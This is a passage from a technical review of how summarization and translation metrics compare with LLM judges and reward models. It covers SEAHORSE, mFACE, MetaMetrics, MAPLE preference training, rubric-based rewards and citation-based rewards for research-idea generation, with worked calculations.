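Gehrmann's second test uses *SEAHORSE* (2023), a collection of 96,645 summaries in six languages. Trained raters answered up to six yes-or-no questions about each summary. Gehrmann chose the question about attribution, meaning whether the source article supports everything in the summary. He gave several language models the raters' instructions, asked for a yes or no, and used separate validation data to improve the prompt.

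The best language model's answers had a correlation of 0.50 with the raters' answers. The SEAHORSE team fine-tuned mT5-XXL, a 13-billion-parameter multilingual model, on their training data, and the resulting metric had a correlation of 0.59. With 7,793 test summaries, the standard error of a correlation of 0.50 is less than 0.01, so chance does not explain the gap. Differences in how the two figures were obtained may explain much of it.

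First, the figures probably describe different sets of summaries. Gehrmann could not obtain the how-to guides in the data, so he tested the language models only on the 7,793 news summaries among the 18,330 test examples. His figures for the fine-tuned metric and two weaker baselines match those *SEAHORSE* gives for the full test set, so he apparently copied them instead of recalculating them for the news summaries.

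Second, the fine-tuned metric returns a graded score, while the language models could answer only yes or no. Rounding a graded score to yes or no usually lowers its correlation with human answers. For a randomly chosen supported summary and a randomly chosen unsupported one, the metric gives the supported one the higher score 85 percent of the time. If the scores in each group follow normal distributions with the same spread, this means that the two group averages are d = 1.47 standard deviations apart. With equal numbers of supported and unsupported summaries,

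correlation of the graded score = d / √(d² + 4) = 0.59, and

correlation after rounding at the midpoint = 2Φ(d/2) − 1 = 0.54,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The first value matches the reported one, so the assumptions seem reasonable. They imply that rounding would remove more than half of the metric's lead. The rounded metric would match the raters' answers about 77 percent of the time, compared with 73.9 percent for the best language model.

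The human answers are noisy as well. Raters agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, and the best language model agreed with them about as often. If all disagreement between raters were random error, each rater would be wrong about 16 percent of the time, the best language model about 15 percent, and the rounded metric about 10 percent. Gehrmann noted that every model scored lowest on English. Noisier labels may be part of the reason, since raters agreed on attribution in only 69 percent of English cases, compared with 81 percent in German. However, agreement was even lower in Vietnamese, where the models scored higher than in English.

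The comparison also lacks a reward model fitted to preference pairs. It tests a dedicated metric against LLM judges, and Gehrmann concludes only that it remains unclear whether such judges have caught up with dedicated metrics. All the language models in his two tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### How much comes from training on the same kind of data

Unlike the language models, the fine-tuned metric was trained on data from the same annotation project that supplied its test labels. Two tests in *SEAHORSE* help show how much this matters.

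One test uses mFACE, a separate collection of ratings in 45 languages with the same definition of attribution. The SEAHORSE metric reached a correlation of 0.52 on it, as high as that of a metric trained on mFACE itself. An entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, reached 0.34. The SEAHORSE metric had therefore learned something that carried over to new ratings and languages. But mFACE contains only summaries of BBC news articles, which also supplied part of the SEAHORSE data, so the test did not cover a new kind of text.

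The other test uses TRUE, a set of English benchmarks for factual consistency. On all five summarization data sets, the SEAHORSE metric ranked supported texts above unsupported ones more often than an entailment model did, in one case 87 percent of the time compared with 79. The entailment model was slightly ahead on two of the three dialogue data sets and clearly ahead on the third. It also led on the remaining three data sets, by as much as 98 to 78 percent, but it had been trained on their training portions. The model with more relevant training data usually scored better.

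Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, found a similar result on a task where even experts would struggle. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict how often other papers would cite a computer science paper, given only its research goal and idea. The model chose among five classes, from fewer than about 0.3 citations a year to 40 or more, and was right for 48.0 percent of papers. GPT-5, without training on the task, was right for 27.7 percent, and the original Qwen3-8B for 20.7 percent.

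The original model's errors show that it put nearly every idea in the second-highest class, which contains 20.7 percent of the test papers. Exact accuracy also penalizes a scorer that ranks ideas well but misplaces the class boundaries. Rank correlation depends much less on the boundaries, and it was still higher for the fine-tuned model (0.76) than for GPT-5 (0.40).

Training on the same kind of data thus plausibly explains much of the remaining gap on SEAHORSE. Running the fine-tuned metric and the prompted models on mFACE would test this directly, since neither had learned from the judgments of mFACE's raters. Even if the metric's advantage comes entirely from its data, a developer who has suitable labels can still benefit from it. Gehrmann notes that a prompted judge may be the better choice where no such labels exist, since most of those he tested did better than the entailment model.

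### Borrowing a method instead of a model

MetaMetrics, a training method that has been applied in both fields, tunes a combination of existing metrics to human preferences. According to Gehrmann, it scored highly on both the 2024 WMT metrics task and the RewardBench leaderboard, but with different models. The method of combining scorers therefore transferred between the fields, but these results don't show that one combined scorer can serve both purposes.

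Tuning the weights used to combine metrics can matter, because a plain average can be worse than the best metric alone. Suppose metrics A and B have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4. Their plain average has an error variance of 1.25, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.8, the lowest possible value.

The tuned weights reflect how accurate each metric is on ordinary outputs. If a policy trained on the combined score produces a text that metric A overrates by 5 points, the combined score is 4 points too high, compared with 2.5 points for the plain average. Tuning can therefore reduce random error in an evaluation but make over-optimization worse. As in any ensemble, combining the metrics does not remove errors they share.

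Remedy is a translation metric trained with a method from reward modeling, which fits preference pairs instead of raw scores. Preference pairs suit translation ratings because they remove differences in strictness between raters. Suppose a lenient rater gives two translations of a sentence 90 and 80, and a strict rater gives them 70 and 60. A regression metric has to fit these conflicting scores, and its best predictions are the averages, 80 and 70. But both raters prefer the first translation, so their preference pairs agree. Pairs also remove differences in difficulty between sentences, as long as both translations in a pair have the same source.

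Pairwise comparisons do not remove a preference that raters share, such as the one crowd workers showed for literal translations. They also lack the fixed scale of a regression metric, so judging whether a translation is good enough to publish also requires tying the scores to a known standard.

### Training a policy on graded ratings

MAPLE began as training data, and Zhu and colleagues developed a method for it that combines ideas from both fields. They started from a weakness of ordinary preference training. If two translations are both acceptable and differ only slightly in word order, training on a bare preference label still makes the policy less likely to produce one of them. The 1-to-6 ratings show that the difference is small.

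The method uses no separate reward model. It treats the policy's own probability for a translation as its score and multiplies the difference between two scores by the gap d between their ratings:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(d × (ln π(y₁|x) − ln π(y₂|x))).

For a list of five translations, the full formula compares each with all those rated below it. A second loss trains the policy to imitate the best translation and serves the same purpose as the next-word loss in earlier work that used metrics as rewards.

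If two translations are equally probable, the strength of the push towards the better one is d/2, where d is the rating gap, so a gap of 3 points has 15 times the influence of a gap of 0.2. Near-ties have less influence only at first. Once the better translation in each pair is 20 times as probable as the other, a gap of 3 has almost no influence left, and a gap of 0.2 has almost 200 times as much. The formula slows learning from near-ties but never stops pushing the policy to separate them. In practice, short training and the imitation loss limit the damage.

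Zhu and colleagues applied the method to their own 7-billion-parameter translation model using about 4,400 source sentences. The table gives average COMET scores for the four directions on the 2022 WMT test set.

| Further training | COMET |
|---|---|
| None | 81.25 |
| Imitating the reference translations | 82.07 |
| Imitating the best-rated translations | 82.06 |
| Preference training with rating gaps | 83.00 |

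Training did not use COMET, so the metric did not interfere directly. Human raters confirmed the gain, scoring the new model's translations 3.7 to 5.7 percent higher than the original model's, depending on the translation direction, and 2.5 to 5.0 percent higher than those of the model that had imitated references. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend 1.7 percentage points either way.

The same ratings also improved two other language models, which had not produced the rated translations. Fine-tuning the team's model on up to 1.4 million ordinary sentence pairs gave a lower COMET score than using the ratings. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the ratings, because 4,400 examples with five translations and two raters each require 44,000 professional judgments, while the sentence pairs already existed.

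The method keeps the size of a preference, which most reward-model training discards, and has no separate learned scorer for a policy to exploit. Errors the translators share would still enter the training. The policy also learns from a fixed set of translations, so nobody rates the new kinds of output it may begin to produce.

### Scoring one aspect at a time

Gehrmann expects that rubric-based rewards, with their separate criteria, can reduce the problems of optimizing one number. *SEAHORSE* helps test this idea because its raters answered separate questions about the same summaries. The table gives the percentage of yes answers for summaries by two versions of Google's PaLM language model and for the human-written references.

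| Source of the summary | No needless repetition | Supported by the article | Contains the main ideas | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM prompted with one example | 85 | 71 | 57 | 47 |
| PaLM fine-tuned on summaries | 98 | 69 | 71 | 56 |
| Human reference | 97 | 54 | 68 | 43 |

The prompted version scores best on attribution, probably because it copies. In 14 percent of its summaries, the first fifth was identical to the beginning of the article. A developer who rewarded attribution alone would favor this version, although the fine-tuned one is better on the other three questions. Separate criteria can thus counteract a feature such as copying, as long as one of them penalizes its side effects.

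Criteria can also overlap without the developer noticing. The SEAHORSE instructions treat a summary as concise only if it is supported by the article and covers the main ideas. When raters answered no on either support or main ideas, they also answered no on conciseness more than 99 percent of the time. If a developer gave one point for each of the six questions and trained a policy on the total, the policy would nearly always lose two points for an unsupported claim but only one for a grammatical error, even though the questions had equal weights.

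A scorer judges some aspects of a text better than others. The fine-tuned SEAHORSE metrics correlated at 0.86 with human answers about repetition but at only 0.45 with answers about grammar. A policy trained on the sum of the metrics' scores has many more errors to exploit in the grammar score. Developers who train on a rubric therefore need to test each criterion separately, as metrics researchers do.

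*mR3* (2025) presents multilingual reward models that are not tied to one rubric, and lists RewardBench, a version of it in 23 languages, and IndoPref among its test sets. IndoPref has human labels for 4,099 pairs of responses to 522 prompts. The prompts were written in Indonesian for the data set, which makes them a better test of a reward model in that language than prompts translated from English. But a benchmark of preference pairs checks only the final choice, so it would not detect a model that chose correctly while misjudging every criterion in the rubric. This could happen, just as reward models can give the wrong reasons for a correct choice.

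The criteria also need shared definitions. Gehrmann notes that even "hallucination rate" has widely different meanings in different papers. The mFACE results suggest how much a mismatch in definitions can hurt performance. On attribution, which both projects define in the same way, the SEAHORSE metric did as well as a metric trained on mFACE. On mFACE's question about overall quality, for which the SEAHORSE team had to use the nearest of its own questions, the SEAHORSE metric had a correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the metric trained on mFACE. The difference in definitions may not explain the whole gap, because the SEAHORSE metric was better at ordering good and bad summaries on that question, by 70 to 61 percent.

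### A citation scorer used as a reward

Kale and colleagues used their citation scorer to train a language model that proposes research ideas. They first evaluated the scorer much as metrics researchers would, by its accuracy, the size of its errors and its rank correlation with real outcomes. Then they turned its five classes into rewards of 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5. For each research goal, the model wrote four ideas, and the training algorithm compared each idea's reward with the average of the four.

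Like the clusters in *Discretizing Reward Models*, these classes keep the policy from learning from some tiny, meaningless score differences. But the algorithm, a variant of GRPO, also divides by the standard deviation of the four rewards, which discards the size of the remaining gaps. If three ideas score 2.5 and one scores 3.75, the best idea ends up 1.73 standard deviations above average. The result is the same if three score 0 and one scores 5.

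To avoid misleading results, the team trained the scorer and the policy on separate halves of their papers, so that the policy could not benefit from ideas the scorer had memorized. They also evaluated the policy by comparing its ideas with the idea in a real paper on the same research goal, rather than by the scorer's output. By this measure, the share of ideas that a majority vote counted as impactful rose from 30.66 percent for the original model to 51.66 percent for the trained policy. Training only to imitate ideas from papers lowered it to 26.61 percent.

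The evaluation uses a different procedure from the reward but still depends on citations, because it weights each comparison by how often other researchers cited the real paper. Citations reflect the popularity of a topic or method as well as the merit of an idea. If the policy has learned to suggest fashionable methods, that may raise its scores on both the reward and the evaluation. Splitting the data does not solve this problem, because both halves contain the same pattern. Experts could test for it by judging the ideas without seeing citation counts.

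### Recommendations that remain untested

Gehrmann recommends that researchers evaluate every new method for modeling preferences on benchmarks from both fields. MetaMetrics and his own two tests come closest to this. Between them, they have tested a metric and a trained reward model on the same reward-model benchmark, but his paper does not include the reverse test of a conventional reward model on a metrics benchmark such as SEAHORSE.

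Such tests will not work for every scorer. The SEAHORSE team left BLEURT and BERTScore out of its comparison because both need a reference summary, and its raters had judged summaries without one. Reward models also reflect their developers' own rules, so Gehrmann calls for public standards for judging offensive or undesirable content and openness about the rules developers use. Until these exist, a reward model could score low either because it is bad or because its developers followed different rules.

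He also wants the fields to agree on how to handle ties, measure segment-level agreement and check calibration. Each field has methods for some of this, but his paper does not test whether sharing them leads to better scorers. The advice is sensible because the procedures take little effort and address known faults, but it is unknown how much it would improve a trained policy.

Another proposal is for metrics researchers to replace outdated scorers as quickly as reward-model researchers do. Under that practice, the proposer's own comparison would have included the 2023 version of CometKiwi. But scores from different years would no longer be comparable unless researchers ran the old and new scorers on the same outputs for a time.

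Shared test data need more care than shared procedures. Zhu and colleagues published MAPLE to train translation models, and within months Gureja and colleagues had turned part of it into a test of reward models. Anyone who trains a scorer on MAPLE and then reports its result on the translation part of M-RewardBench may be testing it on its own training data. The SEAHORSE team planned for this problem by taking the summaries for training its metrics from articles in the validation sets of existing collections, and the summaries for testing them from the test sets. Developers can therefore use the metrics to improve a summarizer and then run its final test on articles the metrics were not trained on.
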